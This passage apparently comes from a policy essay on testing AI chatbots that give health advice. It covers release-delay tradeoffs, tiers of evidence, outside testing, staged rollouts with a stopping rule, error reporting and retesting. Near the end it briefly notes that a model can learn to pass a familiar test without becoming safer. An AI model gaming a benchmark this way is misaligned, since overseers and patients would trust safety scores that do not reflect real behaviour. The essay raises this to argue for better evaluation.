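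Delaying a new general model can do similar harm, because people keep asking the old one, which may give worse advice. Suppose the old model gives dangerous advice in 2% of emergencies. The new one has a 90% chance of doing so in only 1%, and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that raises its rate to 5%. A test would find the fault, and the lab would then keep the old model. Without a test, nobody would notice the fault for a year.

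| Lab's choice | Emergencies with dangerous advice, average over the first year |
|---|---|
| Release at once | 1.40% |
| Test for one week, then decide | 1.12% |
| Test for six months, then decide | 1.55% |

With these illustrative numbers, a six-month trial would do more harm than an immediate release, but a one-week test would do less. The objection is therefore a good reason not to demand a long clinical trial of every general model, but it doesn't justify skipping a short test. The lab has more reason to know how well its model answers health questions if hundreds of millions of people will ask them anyway.

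The objection to waiting is weaker when a lab sells a health product. People who type a question into a general chatbot have already decided to ask, but a company that invites people to connect their medical records, or sells a clinical version to hospitals, encourages its users to rely on the model more. If the company delays the product, those users can keep using the general chatbot or their existing methods, so they lose less.

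General use and medical services can be hard to separate. ChatGPT, for example, can now use connected health records in any conversation, so what the product does is a better test than whether it has a health tab. Answering a question about cholesterol is a general use, while reading someone's blood results and advising them when to see a doctor is close to a medical service.

### Evidence in proportion to the offer

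A lab should have stronger evidence when it promises more. The three levels below would fit the cases, though a regulator might reasonably set them differently.

| What the lab offers | Evidence before launch |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot that answers health questions | A comparison with the previous model on several hundred different emergencies |
| A health feature that uses personal records and advises on urgency | A study in which members of the public use the feature, with a control group |
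| A product for hospitals | A silent trial, then a comparison of clinicians with and without the product |

A lab could respond by advertising less, as makers already do to stay outside device law. If the required evidence depended only on advertising, the most honest companies would face the heaviest duties. The first level should therefore apply to any chatbot that many people use for health questions, whatever its terms of use. The higher levels should depend on functions as well as marketing, much as the FDA considers both under its wellness policy.

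### Outside tests of the finished product

Outside testers should test the product that people will use, including its hidden instructions, connected records and crisis messages. A test of the model alone would have missed that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared inconsistently. The testers should choose the test cases and keep them secret from the lab.

Outside testing need not slow every release. The Mount Sinai team collected its original 960 responses within three days. Writing the cases and agreeing on the right advice is slower, but doctors can do both while the lab is still training the model. A study with members of the public takes longer, so it makes sense only for the second and third levels in the table.

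A more serious worry is that a hospital dependent on a lab for early access and money may soften its conclusions. The right to publish without the lab's approval would help, as would payment through a fund that several labs contribute to. But a lab could still choose assessors it expects to be lenient.

### Staged releases with a stopping rule

Labs already release some models in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout to a limited set of organisations, then to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. ChatGPT Health also began with a waitlist.

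A small first stage limits the number of people a fault can harm, but somebody also has to measure the results and decide in advance what would stop the expansion. For example, doctors could review 1,000 conversations a week in which users describe sudden symptoms, and the lab could stop admitting new users if more than five contained dangerously mild advice. If 1% of all such conversations contained dangerously mild advice, the rule would detect the problem in a given week about 93% of the time. If the rate were an acceptable 0.2%, the rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of weeks.

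Even an acceptable product would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one false alarm over six months of weekly checks. The lab should therefore first respond to an alarm by pausing new sign-ups and investigating, not by withdrawing the product. Doctors may be unable to judge from a chat how ill someone was, so the lab would need to ask some users, with their consent, what happened next.

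A waitlist also makes a trial easy to run. If OpenAI had admitted people to ChatGPT Health in random order and surveyed everyone on the list, those still waiting would have served as a control group, as Penda's clinicians without AI Consult did. Some people would have waited longer for a useful product, but a waitlist makes people wait anyway.

### Reports of serious errors

OpenAI already collects some of the information that the public would need. It monitors live health conversations for possible factual errors, and in June it reported that the share of responses with a flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the share itself. A 71% fall could take the rate from 10% to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. Per billion responses, the first would leave 29 million with flagged errors and the second 290,000.

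Labs should publish these rates with definitions and report serious cases to a regulator or an independent body. Outsiders now often learn of errors from journalists. Çıtak (2026) writes that Google removed some AI features after the Guardian found inaccuracies in some of Google's AI search summaries.

A lab that records its failures creates evidence that can be subpoenaed and used against it in lawsuits, so the FTC's inquiry could make some companies more reluctant to keep such records. Requiring every large lab to report its failures would reduce this problem, because no company could gain by keeping fewer records. Raw counts of failures would make the most popular chatbot look the most dangerous, so the reports should also give the number of conversations checked.

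### Retests after model changes

OpenAI published five system cards or addenda for new models between 3 September and 17 November 2026. Even a model's name may not identify which version someone tested. In August, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while some products still used the July version, and it distinguished the two only by month.

Newer models are usually better overall, but not always on the point that matters. Astra scored 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Consensus, a subset of the benchmark limited to criteria that several doctors agreed on, both scored 95.5. That may be close to the highest score the marking allows, but the equal scores are no evidence that Astra handles those basic points better.

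A lab could not repeat a six-month trial for each of these releases, but it could test every release on a standard set of several hundred emergencies, including those an earlier version got wrong, and compare the results with the previous version's. It would need a full study with users only when the product gains a new function or the short test shows a large change. Labs would need to replace some of the cases regularly, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming safer. Someone should also check before each release that the test ran correctly, since OpenAI found the fault in Astra's health scores only after launch.
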